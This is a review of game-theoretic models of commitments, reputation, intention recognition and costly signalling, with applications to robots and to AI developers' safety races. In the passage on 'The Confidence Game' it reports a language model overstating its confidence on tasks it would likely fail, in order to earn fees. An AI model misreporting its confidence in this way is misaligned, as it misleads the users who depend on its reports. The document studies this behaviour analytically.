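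With no rewards or punishments, the agreement increased cooperation only when it required three of the five players to commit. When it required fewer, only players that never committed survived, and when it required more, only players that always committed did. In both cases everyone made the same choice, so committing no longer distinguished cooperators from defectors. With a threshold of three, both kinds of player survived, and conditional cooperators could sometimes withhold cooperation when they were likely to be exploited.

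Flores and Han then gave an institution a budget to punish players that committed and defected. This worked best when four or five players had to commit for an agreement to form, because agreements then formed often and the institution could punish players that broke them. With low thresholds, defectors escaped punishment by never committing. A threshold of three or four sustained some cooperation with weaker punishment, but cooperation dominated only with a high threshold and strong punishment.

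Rewarding players that committed and cooperated worked about equally well at every threshold. At low thresholds, where the difficulty is getting cooperators to commit at all, rewards were the better use of the budget because they give cooperators a reason to join the agreement, while penalties give defectors a reason to stay out. The comparison does not include the source of the money, since the institution always has a fixed budget for each group and no player pays towards it.

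Commitments can also help when nobody is tempted to exploit anyone but the parties need to take different roles. Suppose two firms would both do better by adopting different technologies, but each would prefer the more profitable one. In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020), a firm can pay ε to propose an advance deal on who adopts which technology, and a firm that breaks the deal pays δ. This model also includes acceptors, which leave it to others to propose the deal.

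*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) presents a later model in which the firm with the more profitable technology compensates the other. A dishonest firm can join the deal and then adopt whichever technology it would have chosen anyway. It withholds the compensation it owes if it adopts the more profitable technology, and still accepts compensation if it adopts the other. The model therefore adds a third party that can reward firms for complying or penalise them for breaking the deal.

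In some newer models, players who accept a commitment can no longer avoid its cost. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), a commitment forms only if both players opt in, and both then bear its cost. Players can cooperate, defect or leave the game, and their choice can depend on whether a commitment exists. The commitment is not binding, so a player can still join and then defect.

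### Reputation instead of compensation

All the models that use compensation assume that someone can collect it. A court can do this for a lease, but hardly for a promise to meet for coffee. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2023) asked whether the opinion of onlookers could replace the court. In their model, two players publicly declare a joint commitment if both are willing, and each pays an arrangement cost. All onlookers then form a good opinion of players that keep the commitment and a bad opinion of those that break it, but nobody pays compensation.

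Onlookers ignore what players do when there is no commitment, so a player that distrusts its partner can decline the deal and defect without damaging its own reputation. In many earlier reputation models, an onlooker who thought well of the partner would have condemned that defection, and such disagreements could spread until cooperation collapsed. In this model, onlookers only have to agree on whether there was a commitment and whether the player kept it.

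Each of the nine strategies combines a rule for committing (never, always or only with partners the player thinks well of) with a rule for cooperating (never, always or only under a commitment). The most successful strategy committed only with partners of good reputation and cooperated only under a commitment. In most settings, cooperation exceeded 70 per cent almost everywhere that each player's arrangement cost was below b − c. The limit is the same for proposers that split the cost, since each player then pays ε/2 and ε must be below 2(b − c). Reputation can thus support commitments with arrangement costs as high as those that compensation supports.

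Checking reputations did not get rid of the fake committers. Onlookers sometimes mistake a kept promise for a broken one, so careful players turn away some honest partners. Players that trust everybody avoid this loss and gradually spread, and fake committers then exploit them. The most successful fake committers also checked reputations, because they gain nothing by tricking another cheat. The problem grew when the benefit of cooperation was large compared with the arrangement cost, since careful players then lost more by turning honest partners away. Krellner and Han suggest that this may be one reason people spend heavily on public ceremonies such as weddings, although their players couldn't choose how much to spend.

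The model assumes that everybody sees every game and always knows whether a commitment existed, although they may misjudge what a player did. Everyone also starts with a good reputation, so an artificial agent that could return under a new name after each betrayal would escape the penalty. Reputation protects the defector's future partners, but the wronged player gets nothing back. Compensation works even between strangers whom nobody is watching, provided that someone can establish what happened and make the defector pay.

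### Agreements between AI developers

*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) proposed applying these models to companies and governments competing to build powerful AI. Its preliminary results suggested that reciprocity would not be enough. A developer that follows tit-for-tat starts by taking safety precautions, and by the time it responds to a rival that takes none, the rival is already ahead.

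Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, worked out a model of such a race. Two developers compete for a large prize. Taking precautions costs money and slows a developer down, so one that skips them moves s times as fast. With probability p, however, a disaster wipes out everything the careless developer has gained. When the race is short and the prize large, the outcome depends on where p falls:

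| Probability of disaster | With s = 1.5 | Best for the developers jointly | What evolves without commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
| Between the two limits | 33–78% | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

Rules are needed only in the middle range. If developers can punish every rival that skips precautions, at little loss to themselves, they also suppress risk-taking in the lowest range, where it is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. But nobody may know which range a new technology falls into until it is widely used.

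One proposed solution lets developers choose whether to sign a mutual safety commitment, and punishes only those that sign and then break it. Either the partner or an institution can impose the punishment, which slows the offender down. When the risk was low, developers that openly refused to sign became most common. In the lower part of the middle risk range, developers that signed, kept their word and punished partners that didn't prevailed. They skipped precautions against rivals that refused to sign, so refusing gave those rivals no lead. When punishing greatly harmed the punisher, some developers signed and then cheated.

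The case against over-regulation depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless developer, which loses its own gains. Under that assumption, with s = 1.5, a 30 per cent chance of disaster is a risk worth taking. Including harm to the public would lower the highest acceptable risk, and if that harm were large enough, little risk-taking would be worth protecting.

Enforcement is the other weak point. The 2019 proposal plans to drop the assumption, made in earlier commitment models, that violators always pay. It warns that monitoring and enforcement between sovereign parties may be difficult or even impossible, as treaties on climate, fisheries and timber have shown. In the 2021 model, a partner or institution still detects every violation and can always slow the offender down. It is not obvious how anyone would slow down a leading AI company or detect that it had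 quietly skipped a safety test.

The 2021 model is also far simpler than real competition. Its developers take either every precaution or none, a restriction Han acknowledges in the 2022 overview. They adapt by copying the more successful members of a population of 100, but a real race may have only a few leading developers, and after a disaster there may be no second round in which the others can learn from it.

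## When should an agent trust its reading, and when should it ask for a commitment?

A proposer pays to arrange a deal even with partners that would have cooperated anyway. It could save that cost if it knew which partners those were, and a recogniser sometimes does. In 2012, Han and colleagues therefore combined the two in a strategy they call IRCOM, which works as follows:

1. Predict whether the co-player will cooperate or defect, and attach a confidence x to the prediction.
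2. If x is above the confidence threshold θ, act on the prediction: cooperate with a predicted cooperator and defect against a predicted defector.
3. Otherwise, pay ε to propose a commitment. Cooperate if the other player accepts, and don't play if it refuses.

At θ = 0 the strategy only reads, and at θ = 1 it only proposes.

### A worked example

The 2012 model uses the charging robots' payoffs, b = 2 and c = 1, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 4. Instead of running an actual recogniser, it draws a confidence uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each meeting, and the prediction is correct with that probability. A robot with θ = 0.5 therefore proposes a deal in half of its meetings. In the other half, its confidence is between 0.5 and 1, so its prediction is correct three quarters of the time.

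| Partner | When the robot proposes | When it reads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strategy | 1 − 0.025 = 0.975 | 0.75 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Plain cooperator | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Defector | −0.05 | 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Fake committer | 4 − 1 − 0.05 = 2.95 | 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 | 1.35 |

In the first row, two robots with the same strategy share the arrangement cost when they make a deal. When they read each other's intentions instead, each cooperates three quarters of the time, so each gains 2 from its partner's cooperation and loses 1 from its own that often. Against a plain cooperator, the robot earns more by reading than by proposing a deal, because it defects and earns 2 when it wrongly expects a defection. Fake committers are its most profitable partners, since the compensation it receives is far larger than the harm they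 do.

A lone defector in a population of these robots earns nothing when the robots propose a commitment, because it refuses. When they read its intention instead, they mistake it for a cooperator a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Its overall average is 0.25, below the 0.86 that the robots earn from each other. A lone fake committer does worse still, averaging −0.75.

The 0.86 depends on the simplifying assumption that both robots read or both propose. If each robot's confidence were independent of the other's, at least one would be unsure in three quarters of their meetings. Each would then earn about 0.92, if a confident robot accepted the other's deal. The model also counts "will cooperate" as the correct reading of another such robot, even though that robot defects a quarter of the time because of its own misreadings.

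For these payoffs, the combined strategy is risk-dominant against defectors when the threshold θ is above about 0.30, and against plain cooperators when θ is below about 0.76. This fits the simulations, in which defection dominated at low thresholds and the combined strategy became less common again at very high ones. Han and colleagues attribute the decline at high thresholds to the payoff lost in arranging unnecessary deals.

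That can't be the whole explanation here, because a deal costs only 0.05. If the combined strategy's readings were always correct, plain cooperators would have a slight advantage over it at every threshold above zero, just as they do over proposers. It beats them only because it sometimes mistakes them for defectors and exploits them, so some of its success in this model comes from bad readings.

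### Why reading helps most when commitments are weak

In 2015, Han and colleagues put the combined strategy in a population with five others: proposers that always ask, plain cooperators, defectors, fake committers and acceptors. Refused proposals now cost nothing. Chance still draws the confidence x, but the probability that the prediction is correct is

$$y=r\times x$$

up to a maximum of 1. The ratio r measures how well accuracy matches confidence. At r = 1, an agent that is 90 per cent confident is right 90 per cent of the time, while at r = 0.8 it is right only 72 per cent of the time.

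With b = 4, c = 1, ε = 2, δ = 4 and r = 1, the combined strategy was the most common over a wide range of thresholds and did best at an intermediate one. At low thresholds free riders took over, and at very high ones the strategy lost too much payoff arranging commitments. Adding it to the population raised cooperation most when commitments were weak (high ε or low δ), which is when pure proposers lose to acceptors or fake committers.

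To see why, take θ = 0.5 and r = 1. When two agents with the combined strategy read each other, each earns 2.25 on average. When one reads an acceptor, it loses 0.25 and the acceptor gains 1. The 2.25 exceeds the sum of that loss and gain by 1, whatever a deal costs, so reading gives the agents an advantage over acceptors even when ε is high. In a large population, they can keep acceptors out as long as ε is below about 2.67, whereas pure proposers can do so only when ε is below 2. At ε = 2, agents with the combined strategy can also keep fake committers out with a compensation of just over 2, instead of 2.5.

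(The manuscript of the 2015 paper by Han and colleagues swaps the names of the two payoff matrices between its main text and its methods. The weight θ belongs to the matrix for proposing.)

Beyond that limit the combined strategy fails. At ε = 3, the population spent 48 per cent of its time as acceptors and only 17 per cent as players of the combined strategy. It spent 15 per cent each as defectors and fake committers, 3 per cent as plain cooperators and 2 per cent as pure proposers.

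One rule of the 2015 model gives the combined strategy an advantage unrelated to reading. When the combined strategy meets a pure proposer, the proposer always asks first and bears all of ε. Han and colleagues justify this by the time the combined strategy spends on its prediction. The combined strategy therefore benefits from the deal without bearing any of ε, as an acceptor would. The model also deducts nothing for the effort of reading, although even a small deduction can remove a recogniser's lead over tit-for-tat in repeated games.

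### How confident is confident enough?

In the 2015 model, the best confidence threshold for trusting a reading falls as deals cost more and as readings become more accurate, and it hardly depends on the compensation. Han and colleagues add that an agent needs less confidence when cooperation is more beneficial, but they plot thresholds for only one value of that benefit, b = 4.

The usual rule for acting on a guess, which weighs the gain from a correct one against the loss from a wrong one, gives much the same pattern. Suppose the partner is either a plain cooperator, with probability p, or a defector. Trusting a cooperator instead of proposing a deal saves ε. Trusting a defector loses c, whereas a defector would have refused the deal and done no harm. Trusting is therefore better than proposing when

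$$p>\frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}$$

With c = 1, the agent should be more than 95 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate before it skips a deal that costs ε = 0.05, but 67 per cent is enough if the deal costs 0.5. Once ε exceeds c, any confidence above 50 per cent is enough. The compensation does not appear in the formula because a defector never accepts a deal. The agent should be more cautious about trusting its prediction where fake committers or acceptors are common, since a deal would have protected it from fake committers and led acceptors to cooperate.

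The benefit of cooperation matters when the whole population relies on reading. If readers are right with probability v on average, two of them earn v(b − c) each. Against a defector, a reader loses (1 − v)c and the defector gains (1 − v)b. Readers have the advantage when

$$v>\frac{b+c}{2b}$$

which is 75 per cent for b = 2 and 62.5 per cent for b = 4.

Designers shouldn't take the model's thresholds as advice. In one of the 2015 examples θ is 0.28, so the agent can act on a prediction that it rates as more likely wrong than right. Since there are only two moves, it would do better to reverse any prediction with a confidence below 0.5. Han and colleagues acknowledge in the 2012 paper that random guessing already gives a confidence of 0.5, and they describe their recogniser as very inefficient.

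They therefore also tried better recognisers, with confidence drawn from 0.5 to 1, 0.7 to 1 or 0.9 to 1. When a deal cost little to arrange and the compensation was high (ε = 0.05 and δ = 4), agents still did better by using a high threshold and proposing often, even with the best recogniser. When a deal cost more and the compensation was lower (ε = 0.5 and δ = 2), an agent with a good enough recogniser did better by relying on its readings alone. Additional results from 2015, for accuracies from 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 up to 1, show the same pattern.

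The second step of the algorithm has a weakness that better readings make worse. An agent that is sure its partner will defect also defects, but the partner may be an acceptor, which defects only because nobody has offered it a deal. Both players then earn nothing even though the reading was correct, whereas a proposal would have earned the agent b − c − ε. If a refusal doesn't reduce the agent's payoff and the compensation exceeds c + ε, the agent can't do worse by proposing to anyone it expects to defect. It would make more sense to skip the deal only when confident that the partner will cooperate, as people do when they rent to a close friend without a lease. Neither model tests this version. Agents using it would no longer exploit plain cooperators by mistake, so plain cooperators might spread more easily.

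### Overconfident readings

The combined strategy uses confidence to decide whether to ask for a deal, so it can fail even if its predictions are fairly accurate on average. With b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 2, it can keep acceptors out only if the threshold θ exceeds 1.25/r − 1. The threshold must exceed 0.25 at r = 1 and 0.56 at r = 0.8. If r is 0.625 or less, no threshold works. This agrees with the simulations, in which acceptors became the most common strategy when r was small.

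Han and colleagues suggest that a little overconfidence can be an advantage, but by overconfidence they mean a low threshold θ, which is better described as boldness. A bold agent knows the size of the risk it accepts, whereas an agent with a low r underestimates the risk. If r is constant and the designer knows it, raising the threshold corrects the error, though the agent then has to make more deals.

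A confidence is calibrated if predictions made with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a calibrated confidence need not be informative. For example, a recogniser that is right three quarters of the time and always reports 75 per cent is perfectly calibrated. But an agent using it would either trust every reading or propose a commitment every time, depending on θ, and so could not combine the two. The combined strategy needs a confidence that is higher for correct readings than for incorrect ones.

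Models can be well calibrated when the behaviour is familiar and data are plentiful. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), models that predict whether a driver will change lanes had a calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its predictions that were correct) below 10 per cent before any correction. Standard recalibration methods, which adjust the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, reduced the error further.

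Ambiguous behaviour is harder. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, compared six goal recognisers, partly on recordings of vehicles at roundabouts, where drivers heading for different exits follow the same arc for most of the way. They recorded how often each recogniser gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 92 per cent. A neural classifier did this most often, even more than a simple rule based on distance and heading. Its training rewarded it for putting all its probability on the correct exit, even when the path so far fitted several. (Its published rate of confident errors is higher than its total error rate, which is impossible if both count the same moments, so only the ranking is informative.)

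Anschel and Keren's own recogniser made the fewest confident errors. It generates typical routes to each exit, adjusts them to the observed path and compares how well they fit, so it can treat several exits as plausible at once. In the worst tenth of moments, it gave the true exit an average probability of 0.34, against 0.05 for the classifier. An agent that uses the combined strategy most needs to detect its own uncertainty in these ambiguous moments, because that is when it should ask for a commitment.

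Language models can be confidently wrong too. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had them play a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, but each player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated the probability that each of several enemy pieces was royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50 per cent likely to be royal, and only one of them was. Four other model configurations were right in 14 to 50 per cent of such captures, but made only 8 to 24 each.

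This is an extreme case, since another benchmark had already ranked Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of fifteen models. The task may also have been close to impossible, since no predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat chance once the rules no longer revealed the answer. But an agent facing an unpredictable opponent should report low confidence. An agent using the combined strategy with a threshold of 0.5 would have trusted all 62 of these guesses.

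In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open language models from 2024 and 2025 as they played games with hidden information. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate the hidden facts from the language models' internal activity. In repeated two-player games, the probes' estimates of the opponent's strategy were more accurate than those the language model gave when asked. Applying a threshold to the model's stated belief therefore leaves out some of the information in its internal activity.

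Longer observation didn't reliably help the language models, although Han and colleagues expect a recogniser to improve as it sees more of the same partner. The models' belief updates moved away from what Bayes' rule requires, and by the tenth round the correlation between their updates and the Bayesian ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95 per cent of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief that the probe found. Better calibration would not fix this, because an agent using the combined strategy also has to choose the right move once its reading is correct.

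An agent can also misstate its confidence on purpose. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They prove that reporting confidence honestly is not an equilibrium in their two-period version of the game. When they told a language model its true chance of success, it still claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. These reports concern the model's own ability, not another agent's intentions. But a separate service that sold readings of intentions to a firm would have the same incentive if it earned money only when the firm acted on them.

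The combined strategy depends on an agent's confidence that its partner will cooperate without a deal, which none of these studies measured. But their results make it doubtful that accuracy is a fixed multiple, r, of confidence, because the same recogniser can be well calibrated on ordinary behaviour and badly overconfident when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Partners that react to being read or asked

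In both models, all types of partner are equally easy to read, and none can influence how it is read. It is unclear what the agent would base its reading on at a first meeting, with no shared history. Han and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which people who had met only briefly recognised those who intended to defect with more than twice the accuracy expected by chance. Defectors in the model have a strong incentive to make themselves harder to recognise. In the worked example, the robots misread them a quarter of the time. If defectors could raise that rate above about 56 per cent, they would have the advantage over the combined strategy.

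How much harm a disguise does depends on how it affects the observer's confidence. An agent that only conceals its intention, like the van driving midway between two banks, leaves the observer unsure, so the observer asks for a commitment. If the agent instead imitates a cooperator, the observer becomes confident and doesn't ask. The combined strategy therefore gives some protection against concealment but very little against imitation. The calibration results for vehicles don't help here, because Anschel and Keren assume that the observed agent ignores its observer.

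Asking for a commitment may also have a drawback that ε leaves out. Han and colleagues note that people avoid asking for promises when they can predict someone's motives, since the request may suggest distrust and provoke a bad reaction. The cooperators in their model accept every proposal without taking offence. But an agent that asks only when it is unsure reveals its doubts by asking. A tenant asked to sign a lease has more reason to feel distrusted if the landlord usually relies on a handshake than if every tenant signs the same lease. If some willing partners refuse because they feel insulted, the agent loses b − c − ε each time, and should account for that loss when setting its threshold for asking.

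### Later work

No later study appears to have tested the combined strategy with a real recogniser or with language models. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) review the earlier results and conclude that recognising intentions can save agents from costly commitments with free riders, but that formal agreements may still be necessary when readings are not precise and confident enough. Flores and Han cite the 2015 paper in their model of group agreements, but their players don't read intentions.

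In Krellner and Han's reputation model, the most successful players follow the opposite rule and commit only with partners they already trust. They have more reason to be cautious, because a cheated player in that model receives no compensation.

Intention recognition can also be useful after an agreement. Han and colleagues suggest watching a partner's intermediate actions to see whether it is on course to keep its commitment. For example, a robot that has agreed to charge slowly could check whether its neighbour is preparing to do the same. It could also use the agreement itself as evidence of what the neighbour is likely to do. This isn't part of their model, where each player makes a single move and so has no intermediate actions to observe.

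## How can behaviour reveal that an agent is committed?

An agent that waits to see whether its partner keeps a deal may find out too late. The partner's earlier behaviour might provide evidence beforehand, which would be especially useful where nobody can collect compensation. But if a behaviour persuades others to cooperate, agents that plan to defect have a reason to copy it. A signal of commitment is believable only if sending it is worthwhile for a sincere agent but not for one that plans to defect.

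### What a signal has to cost

Suppose that a signal costs k to send and that a partner cooperates if it believes the signal. In a one-shot donation game, where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, being believed is worth b − c to a sincere agent, which cooperates in return, and b to a cheat, which doesn't. A cheat will therefore accept any signalling cost that a sincere agent would. Raising k doesn't help, because it deters sincere agents first.

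Repeated play can reverse this. If a partner never cooperates again after a defection, a cheat gains b once, while two sincere agents each earn b − c per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A signal then separates the sincere agents from the cheats if

$$b<k<\frac{b-c}{1-w}$$

A signal can reveal that an agent is committed if only a sincere agent gains by sending it. If cooperating gives the partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, and another round follows with probability w = 0.9, two agents who always cooperate can each expect to gain 20 in total. A cheat gains 3 in the first round and nothing more once its partner stops cooperating. The signal therefore has to take between 3 and 20 from the sender. If it takes 5, a sincere agent comes out 15 ahead and a cheat 2 behind.

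This range exists only if w is greater than c/b, which is one third here. Under the same condition, an agent that will lose its partner by defecting does better to cooperate even without the signal, so the cheats in the example can't be in the same position as the sincere agents. They may expect to leave soon, for instance, or always defect. The signal is evidence that the sender expects to gain from a long relationship, which is not the same as goodwill.

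The sender also has to pay for the signal again with each new partner. Otherwise, a cheat could show one badge costing 5 to ten partners, paying 0.5 per partner and gaining 3 from each. When the signal works, sincere agents bear its cost. Compensation avoids this waste because only agents that break a deal pay it, but someone has to enforce it.

Gifts are a familiar costly signal. Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, modelled two agents who each choose between staying in a joint venture and leaving with a fixed payoff. If both stay, each gets a random payoff between 0 and 1 that only that agent knows. An agent that stays when the other leaves gets nothing.

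Quillien shows that trust collapses whenever walking away from a venture is worth more than 0.25. Suppose it is worth 0.3. An agent that is sure its partner will stay will also stay if it values the venture at more than 0.3. But then 30 per cent of partners walk away, so staying is worthwhile only above 0.43. More partners then walk away, which raises the threshold to 0.53. Two more steps raise it to 0.81, and after that nobody stays.

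Suppose the agents can now send each other gifts, each of which reduces the giver's payoff by 0.05. Under one stable convention, agents that value the venture at more than 0.38 send a gift, and they stay only if they also receive one. Both then stay in about 38 per cent of meetings. Under another convention, which tends to evolve when gifts reduce the giver's payoff by a large amount, an agent that sends a gift stays whether or not it receives one. In both cases the gift is honest because an agent that plans to walk away gets 0.3 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by misleading its partner.

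That makes Quillien's problem easier than a proposer's. A fake committer in a donation game gains b from its partner's trust, so a gift costing 0.05 wouldn't deter it.

### Faces and gestures

A signal can also work if it is harder for cheats to produce than for sincere agents. The economist Robert Frank argued that human emotions have this property. In his theory, as summarised in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), feelings such as sympathy and gratitude lead people to cooperate even when defecting would benefit them. These feelings also produce expressions that are difficult to fake, which lets cooperators find each other. The theory requires faking to remain difficult, but Manson and colleagues point out that natural selection would favour any mutation that let defectors produce the expressions as easily as cooperators do.

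*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the design of Frank, Gilovich and Regan's 1993 experiment on recognising defectors, which Han and colleagues cite. In groups of three, 99 people talked for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. Each payoff was the charging robots' payoff plus one dollar. Players could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promises. Their 198 predictions of each other's choices were more accurate than chance.

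Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments. The first, with 60 people, found no evidence that participants could predict each other's choices, but the other two found evidence that they could. Combining these with three earlier studies gave an odds ratio of 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), so the odds of someone predicting cooperation were about twice as high when the other player was going to cooperate. The results varied between studies by more than chance would explain.

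An odds ratio of 2.19 indicates only modest skill. Suppose that 70 per cent of people cooperate and that an observer expects cooperation from 80 per cent of these cooperators. At this odds ratio, the observer also expects cooperation from about 65 per cent of the defectors. The people expected to cooperate then do so 74 per cent of the time, while those expected to defect still cooperate 57 per cent of the time.

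With c = 1, even 74 per cent is well below the 95 per cent needed to skip a deal that costs 0.05, but it is above the 67 per cent needed to skip one that costs 0.5. At the higher cost, an agent should trust people who make a good impression and ask the others for a commitment.

Manson and colleagues found no sign that students could tell from a short conversation how others would play a game. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. After the game, the students guessed how the others had played towards them, and 109 of 206 guesses were right, about as many as the 108 expected by chance. In 87 per cent of cases, students guessed that the other person had made the same choice as they themselves had.

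Knowing about the game beforehand may explain the difference. People who know about it can discuss it, so observers can judge a promise instead of a general manner. Someone who has made a promise may also feel bound by it, in which case the conversation produces some of the cooperation it seems to reveal. But the students in Manson and colleagues' study also talked for a third as long as Frank's participants, so the study can't show whether foreknowledge caused the difference.

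The same study tested four gestures that a team of psychologists and roboticists had linked to selfish play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the face and touching the hands. The team had filmed pairs of students talking before a game in which each had four tokens to keep or give to the other, for whom they were worth double. No single gesture predicted how a student would play, but students who made more of the four gave away fewer tokens. The team had picked these gestures from a list of twelve using the same recordings, so the link needed testing on new data.

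The experiment used Nexi, a humanoid robot, because it could make the four chosen gestures without the other movements people make unconsciously. Sixty-four people each talked to Nexi for ten minutes, while operators in another room supplied its voice and controlled its movements. People who saw the four gestures rated the robot less trustworthy, although the gestures had no effect on how much people liked it. Participants who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer.

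The robot experiment shows that the gestures affect what people believe. It can't show that those beliefs are correct, because the operators chose the gestures and Nexi had no intention to reveal. Among the students Manson and colleagues studied, the gestures predicted neither defection nor guesses about who would defect. A designer can also easily leave the gestures out of a robot's movements, so an open posture is no evidence of what the robot will do.

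### Effort and coordination

Work on a shared task is more promising evidence, since such work often has little value to an agent that is about to leave. The psychologists John Michael, Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich studied a related cue in *Observing joint action* (2016). In four experiments, people watched videos of pairs working together and judged whether the partners would resist a tempting alternative. Viewers expected the partners to persist more when their actions were tightly linked than when each worked independently.

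Marcell Székely and Michael studied effort in *Investing in commitment* (2018). Participants played a two-player version of the computer game Snake that became more and more boring, and they could end each round when they liked. They kept going longer if their partner appeared to have put in a lot of effort. The effect disappeared when they knew the partner was an algorithm. In a later version, people who believed they were playing with a humanoid robot also persisted longer when it seemed to be making an effort. The effect may therefore depend on whether people see the machine as a partner.

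These experiments measured how effort and coordination affect observers. They did not test whether partners who work hard stay longer, and the experimenters supplied the signs of effort themselves. A machine could also appear to work hard by pausing for ten seconds before each answer, which uses almost no computation. Work that the partner can check would be safer to rely on. For example, if two robots have agreed to move a heavy crate and one has already cleared the route, it has used time and battery power that it can't recover by leaving.

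### Movement that is easy to read

A robot can also move in a way that makes its goal obvious. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it. The two can conflict when, for example, a robot reaches for one of two neighbouring cups. The most direct reach is predictable, but one that swings wide of the other cup is more legible. In their experiment, people recognised the goal sooner when they watched legible movements.

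The van that hid its destination by driving midway between two banks, 10 km away and 6 km apart, could instead reveal it. Suppose an observer assumes a noisily rational driver with κ = 1 and initially considers the banks equally likely. If the van drives straight to the left-hand bank, the observer is 68 per cent sure of its destination after 3 km. If the van spends those 3 km heading 45 degrees to the left of the midline, the observer is 82 per cent sure, but the whole trip is about 10.5 km instead of 10.

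A van bound for the right-hand bank could start with the same detour, but its trip would be 12 km. The detour adds half a kilometre to an honest driver's trip and two to an impostor's, so it can be a believable signal even in a single encounter. The guard can rely on it as long as sending him to the wrong bank is worth less to the driver than avoiding 2 km of driving. But legible motion is only evidence of where the van is heading now, and doesn't commit the driver to keep going there. Each kilometre towards the left-hand bank means a change of plan would take more driving, but only because of the van's new position.

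### Messages and secret handshakes

Cheap talk costs nothing and binds nobody, so by the condition for a believable signal it should be informative only if a cheat gains nothing from being believed. This can fail even when both players would like to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, each player's best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, but cooperating alone is the worst outcome. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives these payoffs:

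| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 1 |

A player that means to cooperate would like the other player to know it, but one that means to defect would also announce cooperation, because it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player believes the announcement and cooperates. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) discusses the game theorist Robert Aumann's conjecture that, in a game of this kind, an agreement to cooperate gives no information about what the players will do. If a lone defector earned 1 instead of 2, as an agent that walks away does in Quillien's model, it would have no reason to lie. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector has even more reason to lie.

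Costless signals can nevertheless start cooperation in a population. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson considered a population stuck in a poor equilibrium, such as universal defection in the Stag Hunt. A mutant appears with a signal that nobody else uses. It cooperates with anyone who shows the signal and defects against everyone else. With the payoffs above, it earns 1 against the others, as they do against each other, and 3 against its own kind, so it spreads. Robson called this a secret handshake.

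The handshake works at first because the mutants inherit the signal and the behaviour together, and no other agents have had a reason to copy the signal. In the Stag Hunt, a mimic that shows the signal and then defects earns 2 from a handshaker, less than the 3 that handshakers earn from each other. In a donation game, the mimic earns b and the handshakers only b − c, so the mimics take over. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes how plain defectors, which don't use the handshake, can then replace these "defective handshakers", returning the population to its original state.

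Cooperation can outlast the signal that started it. *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (2002), by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, studied costless signals in the Stag Hunt and a bargaining game. Quillien uses Skyrms's idea of transient information to explain his own simulations. When walking away was worth less than 0.25, costless gifts helped populations escape universal walking away, and cooperation could continue even after the gifts had lost their meaning. Above 0.25, agents constantly needed reliable information about each other. Costless gifts repeatedly failed as signals because agents that planned to walk away could send them too. Gifts that cost 0.05 supported far more cooperation.

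New signals can also restore cooperation after mimics have exploited the old ones. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) found in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* that cooperation does better when more signals are available. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) gave 1,800 agents a choice of 100 signals, none with a built-in meaning. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for which ones to answer with cooperation. In one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, a signal spread while it attracted cooperation, then lost its value as others exploited it, and new signals took over. Some cooperation survived, but defection was more common, and the typical meeting was between one cooperator and one defector. In the Stag Hunt, nearly everyone cooperated and the population settled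 on a few low-cost signals.

Many of the successful signals in the Prisoner's Dilemma were not the least costly, but their cost didn't make them honest, because a given signal cost every agent the same amount, at most 0.5, while a partner's cooperation was worth at least 3. Agents used a costly signal because it happened to work at the time. Cooperation increased when agents were placed on a grid and played only with their neighbours, because nearby agents tended to share conventions that a mimic from elsewhere was less likely to use.

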